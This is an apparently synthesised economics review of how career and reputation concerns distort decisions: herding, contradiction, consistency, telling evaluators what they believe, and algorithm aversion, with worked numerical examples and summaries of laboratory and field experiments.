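When the evaluator could see everything, members who had named a colour at the start tended to stick to it. Well-informed members never had a reason to change their minds, so anyone who did would reveal that they were poorly informed. Two members who disagreed at the start often still disagreed at the end, which left blue in place even when the jar was red. In one kind of committee, a well-informed member had seen red and a poorly informed one had seen blue. When the jar was red, these committees were wrong 45 per cent of the time if the evaluator saw everything, and never if he saw only their decision.

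Fehrler and Hughes had expected even more mistakes, because in their model the poorly informed member never gives way. Many students were more honest than the model predicted. Publishing votes but not discussions did nearly as much harm as publishing everything. The model had predicted that it would do no harm, since members could share what they knew in private and then vote together.

The overall rise in errors, from 27 to 33 per cent, is small compared with the uncertainty in the two figures. The shift from one kind of error to the other is much clearer, and whether it matters depends on which error is worse. In this experiment, a correct decision was worth three times as much to the evaluator when the jar was blue. Evaluators earned slightly more from decisions when they could see everything, though this difference could be due to chance.

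### Removing an option instead of hiding the decision

Some decisions are impossible to hide. A local official cannot reform a school system in secret, and her superiors may have to decide whether to keep her before anyone knows if the reform worked. *Constraining to Motivate* (Liu, 2021) suggests that they might get better decisions from her by taking away one of her options.

In Liu's model, an official can keep the status quo or make a moderate or radical reform, and can make an effort to find out which would be best. Some officials want what the evaluator wants, while others want to keep the status quo whatever the facts. The evaluator sees only what the official chose. The official's reputation is for her aims, not her ability, so the model does not solve Prat's problem directly, but she has a similar reason to play safe.

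In a numerical example, the three options are at 0, 1 and 3 on a scale, and the loss from a wrong choice is the square of its distance from the right one. The moderate reform is right half the time, and each of the others is right a quarter of the time. Keeping her job adds 2 to the official's payoff, and finding out the right answer reduces it by 1.2.

If all three options are open, keeping the status quo makes an official look like an opponent of reform. Both kinds of official therefore choose the moderate reform without investigating, and both keep their jobs. An official who shared the evaluator's aims and had no career concerns would value the investigation at 1.25, which is enough for her to carry it out. If she has a career to protect, the investigation is worth only 1 to her, because she would not dare to keep the status quo even if she found that it was right.

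Now suppose that the evaluator rules out the status quo. Nobody was choosing it, but removing it changes what he infers when an official chooses the moderate reform. Opponents of reform now choose the moderate option every time, since it is the closest to what they want, so he has good reason to replace anyone who chooses it. An official who shares his aims can no longer keep her job by choosing it. Investigating is now worth 1.5 to her, so she does it, and chooses the radical reform when it is right and the moderate one otherwise. Her average policy loss falls from 1.25 to 0.25.

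In three cases out of four, the official chooses the moderate reform, the best option still open to her, but loses her job. The old equilibrium, in which every official chooses the moderate reform and keeps her job, can also survive. Removing the status quo therefore makes informed decisions possible but doesn't guarantee them. Liu proves that the evaluator is no worse off in either equilibrium.

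Liu sees an example in China's "experimental points", where the central government authorised local officials to try out reforms and did not let them leave things as they were. Officials whose reforms succeeded often won promotion. But these areas also had investment, good locations and central government support, and Liu does not test how much the restriction contributed to their success.

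## When reputation favours agreement and when it favours contradiction

In Levy's model, judges who want to look able contradict earlier decisions too often. In Prat's, fund managers with the same aim hide what they have learned and do what people expect of an able manager. They behave differently partly because only the judges know how able they are.

### Managers who do not know how able they are

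Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, gave a well-known account of why people agree. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and the second sees the first's decision. An evaluator sees both decisions and later learns whether the investment was good. Some managers are able, but none knows whether she is.

Suppose half of managers are able. An able manager's signal is right 90 per cent of the time and any other manager's is right 50 per cent of the time, so the signal of a manager of unknown ability is right 70 per cent of the time. The investment has a 60 per cent chance of being good (*q* = 0.6). The first manager gets a good signal and invests. The second gets a bad signal. The two signals are equally reliable, so they cancel out, and she still sees a 60 per cent chance that the investment is good.

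If the evaluator expects her to follow her signal, her reputation (the probability that she is able) will be 0.64 if she is right and 0.17 if she is wrong. Her expected reputation is 0.45 if she invests and 0.36 if she declines. In equilibrium she invests regardless of her signal, so her decision reveals nothing about it.

If a good investment gains as much as a bad one loses, someone who cared only about profit would do the same. But if a bad investment loses twice as much as a good one gains, investing makes sense only when the chance of success is above 67 per cent. The first manager put it at 78 per cent and was right to invest. The second puts it at 60 per cent and should decline, but she invests because her reputation depends on how often she is right, regardless of how much money is at stake.

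Agreement alone is weak evidence that people are protecting their reputations, because people also follow each other without career concerns, as the appeals courts in Daughety and Reinganum's model do. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a field experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own signals.

Career concerns can prevent herding. Suppose *q* = 0.5 and a good investment gains more than a bad one loses. After seeing the first manager invest, a second manager who cared only about profit would invest regardless of her signal. One who cared only about reputation would be willing to follow a bad signal and not invest, so later managers could infer something about her signal from her decision.

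### When able people see the same things

Scharfstein and Stein thought that reputational herding required able managers to make the same mistakes. Able managers see "a piece of the same truth", as Moreno de Barreda's *Reputational Herding* (2011) puts it, while other managers' signals are unrelated. If able managers always receive the same signal, they never disagree with each other, so when two managers disagree, at least one of them is not able.

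The table gives the second manager's reputation when *q* = 0.5 and the evaluator expects her to follow her signal.

| Second manager's decision | Signals independent | Able managers always get the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and agreed with the first | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Right, and disagreed | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, and agreed | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Wrong, and disagreed | 0.17 | 0.07 |

When able managers receive the same signal, being wrong alone damages a manager's reputation far more than being wrong with others, an effect economists call sharing the blame. A manager whose signal contradicts the first manager's decision can expect a reputation of 0.50 if she agrees anyway and 0.33 if she disagrees. With independent signals, she would be indifferent between agreeing and disagreeing.

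Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, showed that with signals like these, this indifference arises only when *q* is exactly 0.5. Even with independent signals, the second manager herds when *q* is 0.6, and a herd is certain to form in a long enough line of managers whatever the value of *q*. Correlation therefore adds to an existing tendency to herd.

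If managers occasionally learn the truth for certain, a mistaken herd can last only if their signals are correlated. Otherwise, a manager who learned the truth would eventually break it. When signals are correlated, a manager may go along with an investment she knows is bad. This is most likely if the colleague she would have to contradict has a good reputation and able managers are only slightly better informed than the rest.

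### People who know how able they are

In Avery and Chevalier's *Herding over the career* (1999), managers with no private information about their own ability herd, while those with enough of it contradict others more than they should, which economists call anti-herding.

A version that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe shows why. Suppose every manager knows whether she is able, the signals are as accurate as before, and earlier decisions favour investing with *q* = 0.8. Able managers follow their signals. The others have worthless signals and should always invest. But if they did, only able managers would decline, and declining would prove ability. In equilibrium, the others therefore decline 19 per cent of the time, which makes the two decisions equally good for their reputations.

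Most people have only a rough idea of how able they are. Suppose that *q* = 0.5 and that some managers have private evidence that they are promising. Disagreeing with a colleague is a bad sign about a manager's ability, so a promising manager will disagree only if her evidence outweighs that. If signals are independent, she needs to be at least 60 per cent sure that she is able. If able managers always get the same signal, she needs to be at least 67 per cent sure. A manager who is 63 per cent sure would therefore contradict her colleague in the first case and follow her colleague in the second.

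Dassiou (1999) modelled managers who fully know their own ability and receive perfectly correlated signals, and found that the effects of these two assumptions partly offset each other. An able manager who decides second always reports her signal truthfully, but one who decides first does so only some of the time.

People who know their own ability do not always contradict others. In *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (Trueman, 1994), stock analysts know their own ability but publish earnings forecasts that are too close to earlier expectations and to each other's forecasts. Weak analysts want to be mistaken for strong ones, so whether they agree or contradict depends on what strong analysts do. Ottaviani and Sørensen nevertheless credit the paper with showing that people who know their own ability want to set themselves apart.

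The kind of ability people want to show also matters. Dasgupta and Sarafidis (2005) studied managers who all have the same information about a problem but differ in how well they can carry out a solution. The managers know how good they are at this, yet in any equilibrium where nobody randomises, they ignore their private information when choosing what to do.

Contradiction can also make advice worse. In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy 2004), decision-makers who want to look able contradict their advisers too often, and some avoid asking for advice even though it is free. Advisers who care only about the outcome expect to be contradicted, so they slant their recommendations. The decision-maker then loses information both by disregarding advice and by receiving worse advice. An earlier version, *Strategic Consultation in the Presence of Career Concerns* (2000), stresses that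 none of this requires decision-makers and advisers to compete for the same job.

Competition gives experts more reason to contradict each other. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume that an expert is worth most if she is the only able one. In the example with correlated signals, a second manager who honestly agrees with the first has a 60 per cent chance of being able but only a 20 per cent chance of being the only able one. If she honestly disagrees, both chances are 33 per cent. She therefore gains from disagreeing if employers value being the only able manager highly enough.

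Data on real analysts fit part of this account. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had a record of accuracy, more experience or a larger employer, and less likely if they covered many industries. The analysts who were more likely to be bold probably had better reason to believe in their own ability. But accurate analysts should depart further from the crowd even if they never think about their reputations, so the finding does not show that anyone departs too far.

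### Contradicting oneself

People who contradict others may still be reluctant to contradict themselves. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who adjusts her investment in a project as she learns more about it and wants people to think her information is accurate. She overreacts to what she learns at first and underreacts later.

To see why, suppose the best level of investment varies around the level everyone expects, with a variance of 1. Each year the manager receives a new signal, whose error has a variance of 0.25 if she is able and 1 if she is not. The table shows the standard deviation of managers' changes in investment if they simply followed their best estimates.

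| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Able manager | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Less able manager | 0.71 | 0.41 |

An able manager can trust her first signal, so she makes a large change at the start and has less to correct later. A large first change therefore suggests that a manager is able, while a large change of course in the second year suggests that her first signal was poor.

These managers know their ability from the start. If people instead discover it through experience, Avery and Chevalier's result implies the opposite pattern, with newcomers herding and veterans contradicting others. The Federal Reserve's newcomers fit this second pattern better, because they appeared to move towards Greenspan's position after 1993 compared with veterans.

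In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) offer a simpler model of why people are reluctant to change course. A person chooses between two options and later chooses again between the same two. Able people know which is right, while others get a signal before each choice. If the first signal is right 60 per cent of the time, the second is right 70 per cent, and the two conflict, someone who followed the first has only a 39 per cent chance of having chosen correctly, so she should switch. But able people never switch, so switching would show that she is not one of them. If half of people are able, there is an equilibrium in which she sticks to her first choice, as long as being seen as certainly able is worth at least 43 per cent as much to her as choosing correctly.

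They tested the idea at the University of Bonn. Students looked at a text for 60 seconds and then estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in it. They did the same with a second text, knowing that it contained the same number of e's. The right answer was 233, and students earned money for accuracy. Of these students, 64 could also earn €10 by being picked for a third task. Another 32 students each picked one of two people after seeing how far apart each person's first and second estimates were. A control group of 72 students made the two estimates without this selection.

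Three quarters of those choosing between estimators picked the one whose two estimates were closer together. The estimators competing for the prize evidently expected this, since their two estimates differed by 17.3 on average, compared with 53.8 in the control group. Smaller gaps went with more accurate estimates in the control group but had no detectable relationship with accuracy among those competing for the prize. As Goodhart's law would predict, consistency stopped being a useful measure of accuracy once people had a reason to appear consistent, though most of those choosing still relied on it.

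In a second experiment, 54 students estimated the number of peas in a bowl. Before giving their final answers, they all received a useful clue: the average guess of an earlier group. About half had already written down an estimate, which the experimenter had recorded. Their final answers were further from the clue than the other students' and earned them less money. Nobody was choosing between the students, so this result could reflect a wish to seem consistent to themselves or to the experimenter as much as any career motive.

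The published version, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), also concludes that people value consistency because it is associated with skill. In another experiment, Berg and colleagues (2009) tried to separate concern for reputation from a liking for consistency. They found that concern for reputation better explained why people stuck to a mistaken course.

### Agreeing with the evaluator

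An evaluator who never learns the right answer may use his own opinion as a proxy for it. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this leads workers to tell their managers what the managers already think.

Suppose a worker investigates a question with two equally likely answers. Her signal is right 80 per cent of the time and her manager's is right 70 per cent of the time. He rewards her if her answer matches his view. If she has no idea what he thinks, her signal is her best guess about his view, so she reports it honestly.

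Now suppose she picks up a hint of his view, and such hints are right nine times in ten. Her signal is *y*, but the hint is that he believes *n*. She thinks there is a 67 per cent chance that *y* is right, but an 85 per cent chance that he believes *n*, so she answers *n*. She would do the same if the hints were right only 63 per cent of the time. A larger reward gives her more reason both to investigate and to agree with him, so a firm that wants honest answers may prefer weaker incentives.

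People may also want to show that they have the right aims. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), a policymaker relies on an adviser who may be biased. For example, a social scientist may believe that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism but recommend it anyway because she does not want to look racist.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to be good or bad. Half of advisers are unbiased and have signals that are right 80 per cent of the time, while the rest always recommend against the policy. If unbiased advisers report their signals honestly, an adviser who recommends the policy must be unbiased. An adviser who opposes it has a 44 per cent chance of being unbiased if the policy turns out to be bad, and a 17 per cent chance if it turns out to be good.

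An unbiased adviser may therefore recommend the policy when she believes it is bad, only so that the policymaker will listen to her in future. Morris shows that if future decisions matter enough, her present advice carries no information. By contrast, Iaryczower and colleagues concluded that the Federal Reserve committee's recommendations improved overall when members hid their leanings.

### Choosing an option or giving a number

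Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, explain why readers may reasonably think better of a newspaper that reports what they already believe. Suppose a newspaper reports one of two answers, one of which has a 60 per cent chance of being true. A newspaper that always knew the truth would report the less likely answer 40 per cent of the time. One whose information is right 70 per cent of the time would report it 46 per cent of the time if it passed on its information unchanged. A surprising report is therefore slight evidence of a poor newspaper, so the weaker newspaper has a reason to slant its reports towards what readers expect. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant when readers have independent evidence of the truth.

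With two options and a strong prior, the same behaviour can count as agreement or contradiction, depending on what it is compared with. Suppose the likelier answer has a probability of 0.8. A perfectly informed source would report the other answer 20 per cent of the time. A source whose signal is right 70 per cent of the time would report that answer 38 per cent of the time if it passed on its signal, but never if it combined the signal with the prior and reported the more probable answer. If this source reports the unlikely answer 20 per cent of the time to look perfectly informed, it agrees with the prior more often than if it passed on its signal, but less often than if it reported its best judgement.

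Newspaper readers can combine a report with what they already believe, so they want the source's own information. A court ruling settles a case, so it should reflect the judge's best judgement. This is one reason Gentzkow and Shapiro's model seems to predict conformity while Levy's predicts contradiction.

Someone who gives a numerical estimate faces a different pressure. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* points out that a less reliable source should keep its estimates closer to the prior, so an estimate far from the prior suggests a reliable source. The same is true of the first-year investments in the example above, which typically differed from the expected level by 0.89 for able managers and 0.71 for others.

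The effect again depends on whether experts know their own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) found that experts who know it have a reason to exaggerate if the evaluator expects honest estimates, while those who don't are too cautious.

To see why they are cautious, suppose a forecaster of unknown ability should place her estimate halfway between the value expected beforehand and her signal. Her signal is 2 points above that value, so her honest forecast is 1 point above it. An evaluator who expects honesty will infer that her signal was 2, and will later compare that signal with the outcome. Since she expects the outcome to be 1, she would look more accurate if he thought her signal had been 1. She is therefore tempted to forecast 0.5, because he would then infer a signal of 1.

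### How real evaluators judge

These predictions assume that evaluators apply Bayes' rule correctly. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested this with 282 participants, mostly in Rotterdam. Half worked in two-person committees, and the other half assessed the members' ability.

Each committee could reject a project, which scored nothing, or accept it, with an equal chance of gaining 110 points or losing 120. Each member had a two in three chance of receiving perfect information and otherwise received a random signal. If the two signals conflicted, they cancelled out and accepting the project had an expected loss of 5 points, so the committee should have rejected it. But conflicting signals showed that at least one member was poorly informed. If committees accepted projects only when both signals were good, then by Bayes' rule the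 chance that a member was well informed would be 77 per cent after an acceptance and 61 per cent after a rejection.

Some committee members also earned a point for each percentage point in the average assessment they received. The model predicted that they would accept a third of the projects on which their signals conflicted. That would reduce the gap between the two assessments from 16 points to 5, exactly the number of points they lost by accepting such a project.

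Evaluators thought better of committees that accepted projects than of those that rejected them, and the gap was smaller when members' pay depended on their assessments. But these members did not accept doubtful projects any more often than members whose pay did not depend on their assessments. Renes and Visser found signs that something else in the laboratory had encouraged members without this incentive to take risks, which may have hidden part of the effect of reputation.

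In some sessions, members could also tell evaluators how confident they were in their decision. In theory, these statements carry no information when members want a good assessment, because everyone would claim whatever looked best. About half of the members still made statements that depended on their signals, and evaluators rated members higher when they expressed more confidence. The assessments were fairly accurate when evaluators had these statements and too low on average when they saw only the decision. The statements also made assessments considerably more informative about ability.

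Evaluators do not always adjust well for strategic behaviour. Renes and Visser describe a 2023 experiment by Meloso and colleagues in which one person reported to an evaluator who then learned the truth. As theory predicts, people reported more honestly when the right answer was more uncertain beforehand. When people misreport their signals, accuracy reveals less about their ability, so evaluators should have given it less weight, but they gave it more.

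### Why Prat and Levy disagree about learning the truth

Prat finds that managers are more likely to follow their signals if outcomes come to light more often. Levy finds that judges rule slightly worse if the evaluator always learns the truth than if he learns it only from appeals. These results are compatible because Prat considers uniform checking, while Levy compares uniform checking with appeals, which mostly test contradictions.

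More uniform checking also helps slightly in Levy's model. With *q* = 0.8, the judges' cutoff is a little higher if the evaluator always learns the truth than if he never does. Appeals raise it further because contradictions are what make a judge look able.

In Prat's model, too, it matters which decisions the evaluator checks. In the version where able managers misjudge 10 per cent of bad shares and the investor sees every trade, buying a share makes a manager look more able than avoiding one. Managers follow their signals if the investor learns the outcome of at least 22 per cent of purchases, whether or not the investor also learns how the avoided shares performed.

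Checking the less flattering decision has no effect in Prat's model but does harm in Levy's, because Levy's judges know their own ability and Prat's managers do not. If a manager avoids a share because her signal was bad, her decision reveals everything she knows about her ability, so she expects a check to leave her reputation unchanged on average. A weak judge who follows the record knows that she is weaker than the evaluator thinks, so checking removes the protection she gets from following it.

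### Conditions and predicted directions

These are the directions in which the models predict that people will distort their decisions.

| Condition | Predicted direction | Model |
|---|---|---|
| People do not know their own ability and see what others decided | Agree with others | Scharfstein and Stein; Ottaviani and Sørensen |
| In addition, able people tend to get the same signals | Agree more strongly | Scharfstein and Stein |
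| People know enough about their own ability, and others' decisions are public | Usually contradict others | Avery and Chevalier; Levy |
| Being the only able person is especially valuable | Contradict others | Effinger and Polborn |
| A newcomer knows her ability and makes her first decision | Exaggerate her own information | Prendergast and Stole |
| A person has already taken a position | Stick to it | Prendergast and Stole; Falk and Zimmermann |
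| The evaluator uses his own opinion as the standard | Agree with the evaluator | Prendergast |
| An adviser wants to look unbiased | Avoid the answer a biased adviser would give | Morris |
| A source reports one of two answers, and one is likelier beforehand | Report the likelier answer more often than its signal does | Gentzkow and Shapiro |
| An expert gives a number and knows her ability | Exaggerate | Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) |
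| A forecaster gives a number and does not know her ability | Stay too close to the prior | Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) |
| The evaluator checks the flattering decision more often | Make that decision less often | Prat; Levy |
| The evaluator checks the safe decision more often, and people know their ability | Contradict the prior more often | Levy |

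## People assessed on how often they follow an algorithm

People often override an algorithm's forecast even when the algorithm is more accurate than they are. Most researchers attribute this behaviour, called algorithm aversion, to overconfidence or a dislike of taking advice from machines. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) attributes it to career concerns. A worker who always agrees with the algorithm looks replaceable, so she sometimes contradicts it to look capable, much as Levy's judges contradict earlier decisions.

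### A worker who forecasts with an algorithm's help

Suppose a company asks a worker to forecast whether its cash flow will rise or fall. Both are equally likely beforehand. An algorithm recommends an answer that is right with probability *q*. This recommendation plays the same role as past decisions in Levy's model. The worker also has a private signal, which is right with probability *t*. Half of workers are skilled, with *t* above *q*, and the rest are unskilled, with *t* below *q*. Each worker knows whether she is skilled.

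The manager sees the algorithm's recommendation, the worker's forecast and, later, the outcome, but never the worker's signal. She cares only about her reputation, which is the probability he assigns to her being skilled.

Suppose an algorithm is right 70 per cent of the time, skilled workers 80 per cent and unskilled workers 60 per cent. When a skilled worker's signal disagrees with the algorithm, she is right 63 per cent of the time and should override the algorithm. An unskilled worker who disagrees is right only 39 per cent of the time and should follow it. If everyone did this, 75 per cent of forecasts would be right, compared with 70 per cent for the algorithm alone.

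But this is not an equilibrium. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, an override would prove that a worker was skilled, so her reputation would be 1 even if her forecast turned out to be wrong. An unskilled worker who disagreed with the algorithm but followed it could expect a reputation of only 0.34, so she would override it too. Workers whose signals agreed with the algorithm would also override it.

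Now suppose that every worker reports her own signal. An override then reveals nothing about skill until the outcome is known. After that, a worker's reputation is 0.57 if she was right and 0.33 if she was wrong. An unskilled worker who disagrees with the algorithm would do better to follow it, because it is more likely to be right than she is.

Weitzner proves that the only informative equilibrium lies between these two cases. Skilled workers always report their own signals, and unskilled workers who disagree with the algorithm follow it just often enough to make following and overriding equally good for their reputations. With the accuracies in this example, Weitzner's formulas imply that these unskilled workers follow it 11 per cent of the time. They need not choose at random, because if unskilled workers differed slightly in accuracy, the weakest would follow the algorithm and the others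 would override it.

| | Reputation if right | Reputation if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the algorithm | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Followed the algorithm | 0.55 | 0.30 |

As in Levy's model, a worker who overrides the algorithm looks better than one who follows it if both turn out right or both turn out wrong. But only 51 per cent of overrides are right, compared with 83 per cent of forecasts that follow the algorithm, so the average reputation is lower after an override (0.48) than otherwise (0.51). Unskilled workers override slightly more often than skilled ones because their signals disagree with the algorithm more often. A company could therefore find that its weaker workers override more, even though they do it to look able.

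Forecasts are right 70.6 per cent of the time in this equilibrium. Workers without an algorithm would be right 70 per cent of the time, so the algorithm adds less than one percentage point instead of five. Weitzner points out that a company might not think the algorithm is worth buying.

Some evidence on judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial fits this account. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 per cent of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The remaining 10 per cent correspond to Weitzner's skilled workers. But the others may have been overconfident, which would lead them to make the same mistakes even if they didn't care about their reputations.

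### Why workers override a worse algorithm more often

Weitzner proves that unskilled workers override the algorithm more often when it is less accurate. This table holds the workers' accuracies at 0.6 and 0.8 and varies only the algorithm's accuracy.

| Algorithm's accuracy | How often unskilled workers follow it when they disagree | Forecasts that are right | Forecasts that would be right with efficient use |
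|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 5% | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| 0.70 | 11% | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 71.3% | 77.5% |

An unskilled worker should follow the algorithm in every row, because it is always more accurate than she is. But overriding it is less risky when it is less accurate. When they disagree, she is right 45 per cent of the time if the algorithm's accuracy is 0.65 and 33 per cent of the time if it is 0.75.

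In the formulas, the algorithm's accuracy does not change the four reputations for a given pattern of behaviour. The formulas therefore do not support a further reason Weitzner suggests, that overriding a worse algorithm looks better because skilled workers disagree with it more often. Unskilled workers also disagree with it more often, and the two effects cancel out once the manager knows the outcome.

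In the last row, the company would do better to ignore its workers and use the algorithm alone, which is right 75 per cent of the time. Weitzner shows that this can happen only if the algorithm is more accurate than the average worker.

Weitzner cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that radiologists were less likely to follow an algorithm when its prediction was more uncertain. Radiologists who cared only about their patients might do the same, so this is weak evidence for a reputational motive. The model applies best to important forecasts that workers make only occasionally. If a worker made hundreds of forecasts a month, the company would soon learn how skilled she was, and a single override would hardly change its opinion of her.

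### A field experiment on visible reliance

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested whether people use AI less when an evaluator can see them using it. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market. Each worker assigned 50 blurred images to one of 16 categories, such as bears or ovens. After each answer, an AI system gave its own, and if the two differed, the worker could keep her answer or switch. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time.

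The job paid $10, and 30 per cent of workers would get an offer of a second job at twice the pay. The offers depended partly on scores from a human resources specialist. Almog told everyone that the specialist's instructions were to judge how accurate each worker would be if the worker repeated the task with the same AI.

For a third of the workers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were right. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see.

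| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer right | 55.3% | 56.1%* |
| Final answer right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who were more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from the other group.

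Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Almog checked this by randomly cancelling 14 per cent of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden. Their average improvement from using the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the 20.3 points gained by workers whose reliance was visible.

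These workers gave up accuracy even though the specialist could see how accurate they were and had instructions to reward accuracy. They must have expected the specialist to penalise reliance on AI as well.

Almog tried to reduce this fear by telling half of the workers whose reliance was visible that the specialist knew all candidates had been carefully screened and had good records on Upwork. A good record weakens career concerns in Holmström's model, so these workers should have felt freer to use the AI. But they relied on it no more than the other half did. Some said the message had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

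The estimates are too imprecise to show that reassurance is useless, since it could have removed up to about half of the effect. A good general record on Upwork is also weak evidence of how well someone recognises blurred images.

### Whether evaluators are right to penalise reliance

Almog later asked 93 of the workers who returned for the second job to act as evaluators. Each scored 20 profiles showing other returning workers' accuracy and reliance on AI in the first job. Almog then paired each evaluator with one of the workers they had scored, favouring those with higher scores, and paid the evaluator 25 cents for every answer the partner got right. The evaluators therefore had a financial reason to care only about future accuracy.

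Each percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about one point, and each percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Adopting three more of the AI's recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than giving one wrong answer. A worker who was right 80 per cent of the time and switched to the AI's recommendation on 10 per cent of images would score higher than one who was right 90 per cent of the time and switched on 50 per cent.

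A careful evaluator might consider a worker's reliance on the AI as well as her measured accuracy, because 50 images give only a rough estimate of how accurate she is with the AI's help. Luck typically moves that estimate by about six percentage points in either direction. If the evaluators had known her accuracy with the AI exactly, her reliance on it would have been irrelevant, because she was going to do the same task with the same AI.

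It is less clear that he should count frequent switching against her. A worker who switches often may have given many wrong first answers, suggesting she is bad at recognising the images. But she may also be good at taking advice, which she will need to do again. None of Almog's workers was as accurate as the AI before seeing its answers, and making their use of the AI visible led them to rely on it less and become less accurate. The penalty would be justified only if heavy users of the AI did considerably worse in the second job than light users who had been equally accurate in the first. Almog's evidence on this is indirect, but it suggests that the penalty is mostly a bias.

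Penalising people for relying on an algorithm is easier to defend when the evaluator cannot see how accurate they are. Weitzner cites a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used a computer's recommendations. A patient usually cannot tell how often a doctor is right, so might reasonably take reliance on a computer as a sign of weaker skill. Almog's evaluators had much better information and still penalised reliance.

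### How far the experiment tests Weitzner's explanation

Almog assigned workers to the groups at random, so the experiment gives good evidence that visibility made them use the AI less, but weaker evidence about why.

In Weitzner's model, overriding the algorithm makes a worker look good because some workers are more accurate than it is. None of Almog's workers were more accurate than the algorithm when working alone. Some did beat it after seeing its answers, so knowing when to override was a useful skill, but the number of overrides does not show how well a worker chose them. The workers may also have overestimated their own or their colleagues' accuracy, so they could still have overridden the algorithm to look good, as in Weitzner's model.

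To investigate the workers' reasons, Almog let them choose whether the public feedback on their Upwork profiles would describe them as hard-working, skilled or confident in their own judgement. In the group whose reliance on the AI had been hidden, 12 per cent chose confidence, compared with 26 per cent of those told that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average. Almog concludes that workers fear that relying on AI will make them look unsure of their own judgement.

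This is a little different from looking unskilled. The share of workers who wanted the feedback to mention their skill fell from 31 to about 26 per cent. But in Weitzner's model, skilled workers override the algorithm because they have more reason to trust their own signals, so workers may not have distinguished sharply between confidence and skill. The instructions may also have influenced the second group's answers by reminding them that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers.

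Another experiment suggests that people may avoid AI even when their careers are not at stake. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) gave the same kind of image task to 220 people recruited online. Their chance of a bonus depended only on accuracy and luck, and they all had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won it. Half knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average.

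Those who expected this comparison switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. These effects are about as large as those in the Upwork experiment, although nobody's future pay depended on the caller's opinion, so effects of this size can occur without career concerns. But the participants and setting were different, so the results do not show how much of the Upwork effect came from embarrassment.

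### Judges who follow the algorithm more before an election

Scrutiny can also make people follow an algorithm more. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who had to win competitive partisan elections to keep their jobs. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

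The finding does not necessarily contradict Weitzner's model, because voters check judges selectively. Voters may hear about it if a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out if she detains someone who would have behaved well. Detention is therefore the safer choice for a judge before an election, and here it was also what the algorithm recommended, so the judges may have been avoiding blame rather than deferring to the algorithm. Cases in which the algorithm recommended release would help separate the two explanations. Before an election, judges deferring to the algorithm would release more of these defendants, while judges avoiding blame would release fewer.

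Another problem, as Almog points out, is that an election changes the judge's incentives at the same time as it increases public scrutiny. The study therefore cannot show the effect of scrutiny alone. The Upwork experiment, by contrast, changed what the specialist saw but kept the reward for a good evaluation the same.

An algorithm's recommendation may also protect a judge from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm can point to its advice, much as the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model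 share the blame for a bad investment.

Following an algorithm can therefore help or harm someone's reputation, depending partly on what the evaluator is looking for. A manager deciding whether a worker adds anything to the algorithm may think less of her for agreeing with it. A voter who hears only about disasters may blame a judge less for a decision that the algorithm supported.

### Letting people consult an algorithm in private

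Weitzner considers several ways to stop workers from overriding the algorithm just to appear skilled. One is for the manager to let the worker see the algorithm's recommendation but not look at it himself. He would then judge her only by whether her forecasts were right, so an unskilled worker would want to follow the algorithm whenever its recommendation differed from her own view.

In the earlier example, hiding the algorithm's recommendation from the manager would raise the share of correct forecasts from 70.6 to 75 per cent. But he would learn less about his workers' skill, because following the algorithm makes unskilled workers more accurate. A single forecast would explain 1.3 per cent of the variation in skill, compared with 4.5 per cent when he sees the recommendation. Secrecy therefore improves discipline but harms sorting, whereas in Prat's example of the fund managers it improved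 both.

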